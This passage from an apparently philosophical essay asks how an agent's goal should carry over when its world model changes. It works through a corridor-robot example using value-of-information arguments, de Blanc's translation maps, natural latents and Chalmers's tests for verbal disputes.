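A robot that used the unconditional rule would accept a loss to avoid a perfect answer. It also couldn't distinguish good evidence from bad. At even odds, searching for the designer's notes and following them would have an unconditional value of 0.5 whether the notes were 55% or 99% accurate, because the robot would be equally likely to finish on each square. The standard formula for the value of information gives sensible results here because it is already conditional. Its term $U(a,h)$ uses $h$ to evaluate an act only in cases where $h$ is correct.

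This argument for the conditional rule assumes that exactly one reading is correct. Suppose instead that two people own the robot in equal shares, and one wants it on square 3 while the other wants it on square 4. Neither is mistaken. If a machine names one of the squares at random and the robot goes there, the owner who loses still wants what she wanted before. Each owner values the machine's choice at 0.5 in advance, and so should the robot. The unconditional rule is right here because the robot has to balance two demands and has nothing to discover.

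So the robot can't use the conditional rule to show that there is a correct reading, because it had to assume there is one to get the value of 1. If it suspects that neither reading is correct, its probabilities for the two add up to less than 1, and the rule gives no value for the remaining cases.

Rita assumed that one of her two theories was correct, but both imply that she should refuse the oracle. If she should ask it, both are wrong as complete theories of choice. Russell accepts this and treats the conditional rule as a constraint on whatever the correct theory is. That theory may agree with expected utility about the cases where it is itself correct and differ elsewhere.

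### The coin that Rico should not look at

Russell uses a second example to show a drawback of the conditional rule. Rico is unsure between two theories repaired in this way. One agrees with expected utility where it is correct, and the other agrees with risk-weighted utility where it is correct. He can keep 23 units of utility for certain or take a gamble that depends on two fair coins and on which theory is correct.

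| Correct theory | Payoff if both coins land heads | Payoff if only the first lands heads | Payoff if the first lands tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Risk-weighted utility | 96 | 0 | 32 |

If expected utility is correct, the gamble and the sure thing are equally good. If risk-weighted utility is correct, the sure thing is better, because the gamble has the same chances as Rita's oracle and so is worth 22. The sure thing is better on one theory and no worse on the other, so Rico should take it.

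Now someone offers to show Rico the first coin before he chooses. If it landed heads, the gamble is an even chance of 96 or 0, which is worth 24 by the risk-weighted theory. If it landed tails, the gamble is worth 32. Both are more than 23, and the two options are still equal by expected utility, so Rico can work out beforehand that he would take the gamble after seeing either side. Looking at the coin would certainly lead him to take a gamble that he now thinks is worse than the sure thing, so he should refuse to look.

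The risk-weighted theory can cause this because a gamble's value before the toss may be lower than its value after every possible result. Expected utility theory ranks the options equally throughout, so any positive probability Rico gives the risk-weighted theory is enough to break the tie, even if Rico finds that theory implausible. An agent that always values learning the correct theory will therefore sometimes avoid learning a plain fact if it thinks risk aversion might be rational.

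Russell considers rejecting the claim that learning about values is valuable, rejecting the same claim about learning facts, or treating the conflict as a reason to doubt both. He calls the conflict "quite puzzling" and does not choose among these options.

The robot in the corridor can leave the puzzle alone. Both of its readings are ordinary utility functions, and it takes expectations over them in the usual way. If $u_i$ is the utility function of reading $i$ and $A(s)$ is the outcome of act $A$ in state $s$, the conditional average becomes

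$$\sum_i P(V_i)\sum_s P(s\mid V_i)\,u_i(A(s)) \;=\; \sum_{i,s} P(s,V_i)\,u_i(A(s))$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary expected utility in which the correct reading is part of the state of the world, so Good's theorem applies to both facts and readings. This is why the robot that was unsure about both the reading and the number of squares never lost by learning either.

A robot would face Rico's problem only if its goal left open how to treat risk in utility itself. Doubt about whether its designer wanted it to be cautious is not enough. Suppose the designer asked it to look after a hundred seedlings, and on one reading of that request, saving the first fifty matters far more than saving the rest. On that reading, the robot should avoid gambling with the whole bed, but it can do so by maximising the expected value of an ordinary utility function.

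Dietrich and Jabarian (2019), in *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty*, reach a related condition by asking what one should take the expected value of. Suppose someone is evenly split between two standards of value. One option has a certain outcome worth 4 by one standard and 0 by the other. A second option has an even chance of an outcome that both standards value at 4 and one that both value at 0, but both standards are averse to risk and value this lottery at only 1. Averaging the standards' values for the options gives 2 for the first and 1 for the second, while averaging over final outcomes gives 2 for both. Such rules always agree if and only if the person is certain that the correct standard values a lottery at the expected value of its outcomes.

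However, that result does not justify unconditional averaging in the corridor. In Dietrich and Jabarian's model, the chances of the outcomes do not depend on which standard is correct, but with an oracle they do. The robot's readings meet the condition, but the two ways of averaging still give different values, 0.5 and 1.

### Comparing the stakes

All of these averages add numbers from different theories or readings. The foundation's leader could add them because the book stipulates that a QALY has the same value on both of her moral views. Another of the book's examples shows how much depends on such a stipulation.

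Sophie can become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives, or work for a charity and save 100 strangers. Improving a relative's life does 0.3 times as much good as saving a life. She is 95% sure that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5% sure that they matter equally. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord hold the value of helping her family constant across the two views. Becoming a lawyer is then worth 660 on both views, while working for the charity is worth 100 on the partial view and 10,000 on the impartial one. Finding out which view is correct is worth 0.05 × (10,000 − 660) = 467. She should be willing to spend a little over sixteen years of a forty-year career studying ethics to find out.

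But one could equally hold the value of saving a stranger constant. The charity is then worth 100 on both views, while the law is worth 660 on the partial view and 6.6 on the impartial one, so the answer is worth 0.05 × (100 − 6.6) = 4.67. By the same method, Sophie should now give up less than four months for it. Her probabilities and the ratio between the two careers' values on each view are unchanged. Changing only the exchange rate between the views has reduced the value of the answer by a factor of a hundred.

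It is not obvious what could make one exchange rate correct. In *Bayesian Variations*, Vallinder (2018) examines a standard argument for representing uncertainty with probabilities and finds it less convincing for moral uncertainty, because it would imply that people can always compare value across moral theories. Russell's framework doesn't assume an exchange rate. He shows that an agent that values even partial information about the correct theory must act as if it were adding up utilities from different theories, and so as if it had an exchange rate. But many exchange rates would satisfy this requirement.

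Where there is no basis for comparison, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend rescaling the theories so that their values have the same variance across the options. In the corridor, each reading gives 1 to one square and 0 to the other four, so the variances are already equal. This is a reasonable way to give the readings equal influence, unless the robot knows that the stakes differ. If missing the socket would leave the robot with a permanently flat battery and missing the spot by the door would only annoy a few people, the designer could say that the first mistake was ten times worse. Comparisons are easiest when the readings are guesses about what one person wanted, because she can often rank the mistakes herself.

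### When evidence moves nothing

The robot may also have no good reason to give each reading a probability of exactly 0.5. Some philosophers think that an agent with very little evidence should not assign precise probabilities. They represent its beliefs with a set of probability functions, one for each assignment that the evidence allows, and update each function in the usual way.

Vallinder argues that this makes some kinds of learning impossible, a problem called belief inertia. Suppose you know nothing about the bias of a coin, so your probability for heads covers everything between 0 and 1. You toss it a thousand times and see 500 heads. Your probability for heads on the next toss still covers the whole range, although most people would conclude that the coin is close to fair. This is because, for any number between 0 and 1, the set contains a function that was so strongly biased beforehand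 that it still gives that number after the thousand tosses. More tosses will not narrow the range.

The philosopher James Joyce, who defends such sets, accepts the result because he thinks a person can't learn from data without some prior opinion about what the data would show. For those who disagree, he mentions the option of leaving out the most extreme functions, but Vallinder proves that this remedy fails. Suppose we allow only functions that start with a probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9 and rule out no range of biases entirely. One of them starts at 0.875, as if the coin had already landed heads 3,500 times in 4,000 tosses. After 500 heads in 1,000 further tosses, it gives 4,000/5,000 = 0.8. More tosses would move this function closer to 0.5, but the set contains others that respond even more slowly. A stricter limit on how slowly functions can respond could restore learning,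 but it needs some justification other than the evidence, and respect for the evidence was the reason for using a set.

The robot would have trouble interpreting what it finds. Suppose it starts at exactly 0.5 but has no idea how the designer's notes relate to the correct reading, so their accuracy $q$ could be anything between 0 and 1. If the notes point to "third from the left", its probability for that reading changes from 0.5 to $q$. The notes are worth 0.3 under a function with $q = 0.8$, because the robot should follow them, and also under one with $q = 0.2$, because it should do the opposite. The search is therefore worthwhile under almost every function in the set, but where the robot should go afterwards depends on which function is used.

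We can see which side the coin landed on, but no light comes on above the correct square, so the robot can't count how often the notes have been right. It needs some other reason to trust them, such as earlier instructions whose meaning the designer later confirmed.

### Readings that nobody has thought of

The robot's list of hypotheses may also be incomplete. An oracle that can only choose between "third from the left" and "second from the right" is of limited use if the designer meant a point two thirds of the way along the corridor. Ordinary updating won't add this possibility, because it only moves probability among hypotheses the robot already has.

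Philosophers and economists call it awareness growth when an agent thinks of a possibility for the first time. Vallinder argues that awareness growth is unavoidable in reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together, because that process often involves thinking of new principles. He also points out that rationality constrains awareness growth much less than it constrains learning from evidence.

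The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed the constraint that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities. If the robot gives the two-thirds reading a probability of 0.2, the original readings should drop from 0.5 to 0.4 each. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson replied that this is not a general requirement, because a new idea can bear on the old ones. Suppose the robot realises that the designer might have measured everything from the left wall. It has observed nothing new, but "third from the left" should now seem more likely than "second from the right".

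The robot can allow for its ignorance by keeping some probability for "a reading I haven't thought of". Suppose it gives this 0.2 and each familiar reading 0.4, and suppose that neither square 3 nor square 4 is correct under the missing reading. Anchoring now is worth 0.4. Consulting an oracle that can also answer "neither" is worth 0.8 if the robot would be stuck after that answer, and up to 1 if it would go on to work out the missing reading. The formula for the value of information can't give a more exact figure, because it requires a utility for every act under every hypothesis, and the robot can't assign utilities under a reading it hasn't thought of.

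## Whether a better world model fixes the translation

The robot would not need to assign probabilities to different readings of its goal if the new world model showed how the old goal carries over. When the robot discovers a fifth square, it also learns what it can see from there and which squares lie next to it. That might be enough to work out which of the five squares corresponds to old square 3. If it isn't, learning more about the corridor might be, and the robot would have a good reason to keep exploring before it settles on a reading.

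De Blanc's method for translating goals puts this hope into practice. It uses only the two models to build a translation map, a function that assigns states of the new model to states of the old one.

### Matching two models

The method works on finite state models. Such a model has a fixed number of states, which the agent cannot observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state. Any of this can be random.

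A matrix $T^x$ describes each action $x$. Each column corresponds to a state and lists the probabilities of the next states. In the old corridor, for example, the column for square 3 in the "step right" matrix has a 1 for square 4 and zeros elsewhere. Another matrix, $A$, lists the probability of each sensor reading in each state. When the agent changes its model, the actions and sensor readings stay the same, and only the states differ.

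Let the subscript 0 mark the old model and 1 the new one. The translation map $\phi$ takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. If $U$ is the old utility function, a new state $s$ gets the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

$$U'(s)=\sum_{o}\phi(o\mid s)\,U(o)$$

De Blanc requires $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. $\phi$ should match the models exactly if they have the same structure, and almost exactly if their structures are almost the same. He expects the models to resemble each other because both describe the same reality.

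He then adds a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, from old states to new ones. It need not be a true inverse, despite the notation. Together, the two maps should let each model simulate the other. Suppose the robot wants to predict what happens if it steps right from new square 4. It can use the new model directly, or it can translate square 4 into the old model, take the step there and translate the result back. With good maps, the two predictions agree for every square and action. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and translated states should produce the right sensor readings.

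The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a prediction $Q$ is from the true distribution $P$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

It is zero if the two are the same, and infinite if $Q$ gives probability zero to something that can happen. For two matrices, $D$ is the sum of the divergences between their columns. The method looks for the pair of maps that minimises

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

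The formula printed in de Blanc's paper has an extra map in each sensor term, so the matrix sizes don't match. The version above follows his description in words instead.

His program started from random maps and improved them by small changes. It found several local optima, meaning maps that no small change improves. This was the best map from ten runs:

| New square | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 |
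|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old and new end squares match, and the new middle square is about half old square 2 and half old square 3. For a robot whose goal is to stand at the right end, the last column gives the obvious answer, square 5.

For the robot whose goal was to stand on old square 3, the column for that square gives the five new squares utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The robot should therefore stand on new square 4, which fits reading its goal as "second from the right".

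### Where the preference for square 4 comes from

The robot has not observed anything that favours this reading. The preference comes from the way the method compares the models.

From new square 4, the robot sees neither end of the corridor, so that square must correspond to old square 2 or 3. One step right from new square 4 takes the robot to the right end. In the old model, a step right led there from square 3 but not from square 2, so new square 4 corresponds to old square 3.

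New square 3 matches neither old square 2 nor old square 3. If it corresponded entirely to old square 3, the old model would wrongly predict that one step right leads to the right end. If it corresponded entirely to old square 2, the old model would wrongly predict that one step left leads to the left end. Suppose the map gives weight $a$ to old square 2 and $1-a$ to old square 3. These two steps then add $-\ln a-\ln(1-a)$ to the total, which is 1.39 for an even split, 2.41 for a split of 0.9 to 0.1, and infinite if either weight is zero. The remaining terms treat the two ends of the corridor alike, so the best compromise is an even split, and the program's result was close to that.

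"Third from the left" therefore could not have won. New square 4 has to correspond to some old square, and old square 3 is the only good match. Even if new square 3 had also corresponded entirely to old square 3, the two would only have tied.

In effect, the method counts from the nearer wall, not always from the right. If the goal had been old square 2, the same map would give utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, and the robot would stand second from the left. The nearer wall matters because the method compares the models one step at a time, and a wall one step away immediately changes what the robot predicts, but a wall two steps away doesn't.

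The choice of Kullback-Leibler divergence also matters. Suppose that, for the same corridor, we instead score a map by the total probability of a wrong prediction, and let old squares 2 and 3 correspond to new squares 2 and 4. The errors, summed over both models and both directions of movement, then total 4 however we split new square 3. An even split is therefore no better than assigning new square 3 wholly to old square 3, in which case new squares 3 and 4 tie.

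Someone who thinks that the robot belongs on square 3 can accept every number in the matrices and still reject the criterion. She might prefer a map that preserves the number of steps from the left wall, so that new squares 1 to 4 correspond to old squares 1 to 4. This map has an infinite penalty under de Blanc's criterion, because it implies that the robot should see the right end from new square 4. But she needs the map to carry over a goal. The robot already has a new model for prediction, and the best map for prediction isn't obviously the best for carrying over a goal.

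De Blanc could reply that an old state has no meaning beyond its role in the old model, so a map that preserves the role preserves the meaning. This is a reasonable view of what a reading should preserve, but old square 3 had two roles, one for each reading, and the new corridor separates them.

The method also loses the most information at the square in dispute. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is true of the old squares, where squares 2 and 3 each return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85. But new square 3 does so with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to come back as square 2 or square 4.

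### What the robot gains from exploring further

The method computes the map from the two models, and the old model is fixed, so new evidence can change the map only by changing the new model.

Suppose the robot knows that the corridor is longer than four squares but gives equal probability to five and six. The method puts the goal on the square next to the right wall, which is square 4 if the corridor has five squares and square 5 if it has six. If the robot anchors itself now, it has an even chance of choosing the square the method would give it, but if it counts the squares first, it is certain to choose that square. Counting again doesn't help, because the model no longer changes. If the goal is read as "third from the left", even the first count makes no difference, because the goal is square 3 in both corridors.

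De Blanc's proposal shows how little the translation between models depends on observation. He suggests that a programmer could state the goal in one model and have it translated automatically into all the others before anyone switches the agent on. The agent would then learn from experience which model is correct, but the translations would already be complete.

A better model can still supply facts that the old one could not represent. Suppose the robot learns that the corridor did have four squares when its designer wrote the goal, and that builders later added one at the left end. The floor tile that used to be third from the left is now fourth. The robot now has a good reason to choose square 4 if the goal concerned that tile, but the builders' work makes no difference if the goal concerned a position in the corridor. The discovery gives the robot another candidate for what "square 3"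 referred to, but the robot still has to decide whether the goal concerned the tile or the position.

### Maps that fit equally well

Sometimes the criterion doesn't determine which map to use. Suppose the robot has two identical corridors, north and south, and a third action that takes it straight across from one to the other. Its sensors give the same readings in both. Each corridor had four squares in the old model and has five in the new one. The goal is to stand at the right end of the north corridor.

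One map matches north with north and south with south, and another swaps the two old corridors, so that new north corresponds to old south. Both maps have the same score. If $S$ is the matrix that swaps the old corridors, then $S^{-1}T_0^xS=T_0^x$ for every action and $A_0S=A_0$, because the two corridors work the same way. If we replace $\phi$ with $S\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ with $\phi^{-1}S^{-1}$, the swap either cancels or only reorders rows and columns, so the sum stays the same.

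The robot goes to a different corridor under each map, and a program that starts from random values will return one map or the other by chance. Exploring further won't break the tie, since the robot would see the same things in either corridor. The names "north" and "south" can't break it either, because de Blanc requires that the labels make no difference.

The robot's memory might help. If the robot was sure it was in the north corridor just before it changed models, it could require a map that puts its present location there. This requirement is sensible, but it concerns the robot's history, and the formula compares only transitions and sensor readings. The requirement also comes from something the robot already remembers, so waiting would not improve it.

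### Objections to the method

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it is defined only for a certain class of models and would take too much computation for large ones. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes his paper as a preliminary attempt and says that a great deal of work remains. It takes the paper's main message to be that small changes in ontology should yield "near-isomorphisms" between utility functions, meaning almost exact one-to-one matches. The corridor example suggests that even this modest claim offers less than it seems to, because one extra square is about as small a change as there could be, and two sensible readings already conflict.

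Averaging old utilities is also a doubtful way to assign utilities to new states. Suppose the robot values being as far to the right as possible, and the four old squares have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If each new square corresponded to exactly one old square, new square 3 would have the same utility as one of its neighbours, and the robot would gain nothing from that step. De Blanc's map avoids this because it is probabilistic, and it gives the five new squares utilities of 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3. But each of the two middle steps is then worth about half as much as a step at either end, and nothing in the old goal suggests that the middle of the corridor matters less. Equal steps of 0.75 look at least as faithful to that goal. To prefer them, the robot would need a further principle, such as that evenly spaced utilities should stay evenly spaced, and neither model contains one.

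Another objection is that an agent may not need to construct a map at all. Scientists who replace a theory usually learn in the process how the new quantities relate to the old ones, at least in cases where the old theory worked well. This makes the problem easier for many goals, but it doesn't help the robot, which knows exactly how the corridors are related and can describe the relation by counting from either wall.

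### When a translation must exist

The method always returns some map, good or bad. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask instead when one agent can be certain, before seeing the other agent's model, that a translation exists.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, model the same environment. Each explains its observations with hidden variables, or latents, and Bob's latents may be quite unlike Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents assign the same probabilities to two observable variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They also assume that each agent's latent accounts for everything the two observables have in common, so someone who knew the latent would learn nothing more about $X_2$ from seeing $X_1$. They call this condition mediation.

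Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows Bob's latent could work out hers, whatever latent Bob uses. She has this guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, meaning that $X_1$ alone and $X_2$ alone each determine it. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

Alice needs redundancy because Bob's latent might be $X_1$ itself, which trivially accounts for whatever it shares with $X_2$. He could then work out Alice's latent only if $X_1$ determined it. The same applies to $X_2$, which he might equally have used. Conversely, if each observable determines Alice's latent, that latent is part of what the observables have in common. Bob's latent accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine Alice's.

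Temperature is a good example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, any moderately large region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated regions are roughly independent. This is encouraging for de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent. If its new model makes the same predictions about two regions of the gas and explains what they have in common, the model must contain the temperature in some form. The agent can then keep its goal even though the new model no longer includes the atoms the agent used to calculate the temperature.

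The mediation and redundancy conditions don't have to hold exactly. In an example from the paper, Carol starts with no idea of a coin's bias. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median result, and then does the same again. The two medians will usually agree unless the coin is close to fair, so either batch nearly determines the median. The remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. By the theorem, the coin's bias must then determine the median to within about 0.12 bits. But the approximate version of the theorem still assumes that both agents make exactly the same predictions about the observables.

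That assumption fails in the corridor. Let $X_1$ be the robot's position counted from the left wall and $X_2$ its position counted from the right. In the old model, the two counts always add up to 5. The robot's square is a perfect natural latent in that model, because either count determines the square and the square accounts for everything the counts have in common. In the new model, the counts add up to 6, so the two models make different predictions about the observables and the theorem does not apply.

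The two readings come from the same redundancy that made the old concept so secure. "Third from the left" uses $X_1$ to identify old square 3, and "second from the right" uses $X_2$. With a fifth square, the two counts no longer identify the same square.

This limits the theorem's use in any ontological crisis. An agent usually replaces its model because the old one made false predictions, and the guarantee covers only the parts of the world where both models make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar qualification about scientific theories, saying that a concept is sure to survive insofar as the old theory was right about two parts of the world and the new theory explains how those parts are related.

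Most of what people care about may still translate when the world model changes. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to search through every concept compatible with what they had seen. Different neural networks also seem to learn similar internal representations. So a goal stated in terms of chairs or temperatures is likely to still make sense after many changes of theory, and problems will come mainly from cases the old theory got wrong or left out.

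It is less clear how often natural latents exist. An exact one requires a quantity that each observable determines, and the observables must be independent once that quantity is known. In a weaker version, the observables need not fully determine the latent. For example, the temperature of a room might explain both a foggy mirror and someone's goose pimples, although neither is enough to work out the temperature. Latents of the weaker kind are easier to look for in data. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post, argued that wherever the weaker kind exists approximately, the stricter kind does too. One step of the proof was invalid, and a new proof appeared in August 2026. If the new proof is correct, it will be easier to find cases where the guarantee applies, but the guarantee will still require the two models to agree about the observables.

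*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, gives a related guarantee for world models that neural networks learn. It studies a training method called LeJEPA in worlds whose hidden variables change by a steady rule plus random noise, and proves that a network trained this way recovers the true hidden variables up to a linear map. Two such networks should therefore differ only by a linear map, which one could estimate by giving both the same observations. But the guarantee holds only if the hidden variables follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and a robot's position between two walls does not.

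### When almost any translation fits

A translation can also exist so easily that we learn very little from finding one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows this for causal abstraction, a method for interpreting neural networks. Under this method, a network counts as carrying out a simple algorithm if some map connects its internal states to the algorithm's variables. The map has to preserve the effects of interventions, so that changing part of the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm.

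Researchers usually allow only linear maps between a network and an algorithm, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm for the same task, under assumptions they consider reasonable. They assume that the set of possible inputs is countable, that each layer preserves enough information to recover the input, and that for each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it. They also assume that the network solves the task and has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

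In experiments that went further than their theorem, Sutter and colleagues also found close matches in networks that could not do the task. In one experiment, language models had to name the recipient in a sentence where one person gives something to another. The algorithm being matched to the models did this by checking the order in which the names appeared. With a flexible enough map, Sutter and colleagues matched the algorithm's behaviour under intervention in 100% of tests on untrained models with random weights. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly from the start.

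The map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. On a different task, which involved comparing pairs of inputs, even non-linear maps reached only about 50% accuracy for one of three algorithms. Sutter and colleagues think a more powerful map would have done better. So a perfect map can exist but be hard to find or fail on new examples.

Restricting the maps to linear ones gives more believable results, because the maps' accuracy then roughly follows the model's own success at the task. Sutter and colleagues find this restriction intuitively attractive but say they can't justify it formally, and they know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. They also cite a finding by Maxime Méloux and others that a single network can match several different algorithms.

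These results concern what a network computes rather than what an agent's goal requires, but translation maps allow the same freedom. If any map is acceptable, a map can send old square 3 to new square 3, 4 or 1. De Blanc's criterion excludes most of these maps by requiring them to preserve every step the robot can take. Like the restriction to linear maps, this requirement limits which maps are acceptable, and the robot can't find the justification for it by examining the corridor.

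Testing a map on new cases, as Sutter and colleagues did with unfamiliar names, is a good way to discard maps that fit only the examples used to build them. It would not help the robot choose between its two readings, because "third from the left" and "second from the right" each pick out exactly one square whether the corridor has five squares or sixty.

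## Telling a question of fact from a conceptual question

If a robot cannot choose between two readings of its goal, exploring for longer could help when the choice depends on a question of fact, meaning one whose answer depends on how the world is. Observation could in principle bear on such a question. Exploring won't help with a conceptual question, which stays open even when everyone agrees on the relevant facts, because it concerns how a word or a goal applies to them. Philosophers have developed tests for telling the two apart, mostly to end pointless arguments, and with one important change these tests also work for goals.

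### Agreeing on all the facts

In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object, and that could reason without limit. He thought it would be uncertain of nothing. In *Constructing the World* (2012), the philosopher David Chalmers defends a modern version of this idea. Because quantum mechanics suggests that the present doesn't determine the future, he gives his imaginary reasoner the whole history of the physical world. He also gives it truths about what conscious beings experience. Chalmers claims that such a reasoner could work out all other truths from some limited class of basic ones. He calls truths that can be worked out this way scrutable.

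The claim is conditional, so the reasoner only has to know that some further statement is true if the basic truths hold. The reasoner can therefore think about a world that doesn't contain itself, which avoids paradoxes about a mind that has to predict its own behaviour.

The full-information test applies this idea to disagreements. Suppose two people disagree about what a goal requires, then come to agree on every fact they can state without the disputed term. If that would end their disagreement, it was about the facts, and the right observation could have helped. If they could still disagree, no observation will help, because they already agree about everything anyone could observe.

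Suppose two engineers disagree about where the robot belongs. One says square 3 because she thinks the designer had the socket in mind, and the other says square 4 because he thinks the designer had the door in mind. The designer's notes could show that one of them is wrong. But if both engineers know that the designer simply pointed at a plan, they already agree about everything the designer was thinking, and they can still disagree about the square.

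Nobody has complete information, but the engineers can use the test without it. They can list what they might find out and ask whether any of it would change either engineer's mind.

If the disagreement would survive, there may still be an answer, because the engineers, unlike Chalmers's reasoner, can make mistakes and may have missed something that follows from what they know. There may also be no answer, which Chalmers allows for by restricting his claim to determinate truths. If a number is a borderline case of a small number, no amount of information will settle whether it is small. But it may be determinately true that the number is a borderline case, and the reasoner could then work that out. So a robot with full information and perfect reasoning could sometimes learn that its question has no answer, which would be a good reason to stop looking for one. It couldn't always learn this,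 because the line between borderline and clear cases may itself be vague.

### Banning the disputed word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers describes a test that is easier to carry out. One of his examples comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the far side, always facing him. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does in the sense that he is north of it, then east, south and west, but not in the sense of getting beside it or behind it. Once people distinguish these senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

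In the elimination test, the parties stop using the disputed word and try to state their disagreement without it. They look for a sentence that would settle the dispute, so that they would accept the original claim if they agreed the sentence was true and reject the claim if they agreed the sentence was false. If they find one and genuinely disagree about it, their dispute was not just about the word. If no such sentence exists, the dispute was just about the word, unless the word is one of a few very basic ones.

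For example, people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer may still disagree about whether he used the knife, even if they stop using the word "murderer". People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet usually agree about its size and orbit. They may disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition, but Chalmers doesn't count this disagreement, because it bears on Pluto only by bearing on how to use the word "planet".

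This exclusion makes sense for someone who wants to do astronomy, but it is a mistake when the word is part of a goal. Chalmers himself says that words matter in laws, contracts and promises, where people's obligations depend on what a word covers. Like someone who has signed a contract, a robot instructed to "stand on square 3" can't set the words aside, because it has to act on them.

For goals, the parties should stop using the disputed word but may still discuss facts about it. They can ask who wrote the instruction, what she was looking at, how she had used the same words before, and whose usage she would have deferred to. The engineers who disagree about whether the designer had the socket in mind are arguing about what she meant, but this is a question of fact that her notes could settle. The question is conceptual only if the parties still disagree after they agree on these facts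 too.

Chalmers also suggests that when people get stuck on what a word really refers to, they ask what role they want the thing to play and then find out what can play it. If the designer wanted the robot on square 3 so that it could recharge, the robot only needs to find the square nearest the socket, whatever its number. This works for any goal that is a means to something else, but not if standing on square 3 is the robot's entire goal, because then there is no further purpose to consult.

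Real disagreements about goals often mix several kinds of question. In *Value uncertainty and value instability in decision-making*, Hermerén, Brinck and colleagues discuss whether to close a nuclear power plant. The people involved want safety, efficiency and trust, but each of these terms is vague and can be made precise in several ways. Banning the word "safe" would show who disagrees about the chance of an accident, which engineers can study. Others may agree about that chance but disagree about whether a plant with a tiny risk of a terrible accident is safer than one that regularly causes minor injuries.

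### Decisions about language and empty questions

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew a related distinction in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950). He says that to talk about a new kind of thing, people need a linguistic framework, a system of expressions with rules for using them. Internal questions arise within a framework, and its rules determine how to answer them. Within the framework of everyday objects, for example, one answers "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" by looking. Within the framework of numbers, one answers "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" by calculating.

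External questions are about the framework as a whole. One example is whether the world of everyday objects is real. Philosophers have argued about this for centuries without settling it. Carnap thinks this is because they treat it as having a true answer, when it is a practical decision about whether to adopt a way of speaking. Facts are relevant to the decision, since some frameworks are simpler or more useful than others. But usefulness comes in degrees, and it doesn't show that a framework is true.

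How many squares the corridor has is an internal question. Which of them corresponds to old square 3 isn't internal to either of the robot's world models, because the old model has no fifth square and the new model has no rule for identifying squares in the old one. On Carnap's view, the robot would have to adopt such a rule, and no observation could show that it had adopted the wrong one.

However, Carnap's advice is hard to follow here. People can choose between languages by judging how well each serves their purposes. The robot has to choose how to express its purpose in a new language, and if that purpose is its only one, it has nothing else by which to judge the choice.

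In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes what he calls empty questions. In his example, the members of a club stop meeting, and years later some of them start a club with the same name and rules. Is it the same club? The original rules might settle this if they said how members could revive the club. Otherwise, someone could know everything that had happened and still be unable to answer, because "it is the same club" and "it is a new club" are two descriptions of the same events, not two possibilities, one of which might turn out to be real. Parfit adds that we can still give an empty question an answer, and that one description may be better than another.

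This gives the robot a quick test, which is to ask whether its two readings correspond to two ways the world might be. They do if the designer may have been thinking of either the socket or the door, but not if she is known to have had nothing in mind except the plan. The robot's choice still matters in the second case, because standing on square 3 and standing on square 4 are different events, even if there is no fact about which one the goal required.

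### Water and jade

The history of science has examples of both kinds of question. In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people can use a word for a substance without knowing what the substance is. On their account, people attached the word "water" to the liquid in their rivers and lakes, and meant it to cover whatever is the same kind of stuff. That liquid was H2O long before anyone knew any chemistry, so the word already applied only to H2O. Putnam imagined a distant planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. He held that XYZ would not be water, and that this was as true in 1750 as it is today.

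Suppose that in 1750 someone's goal is to keep a tank full of water, and a visitor offers to fill it with XYZ. Two of the tank owner's servants disagree about whether to accept. If they stop using the word "water", they can still disagree about whether the visitor's liquid has the same composition as the liquid in the river. If Kripke and Putnam are right about how the servants use the word, agreeing on this would end the dispute. Whether the compositions match is a question of fact, so the servants have good reason to wait a few decades until chemists can answer it.

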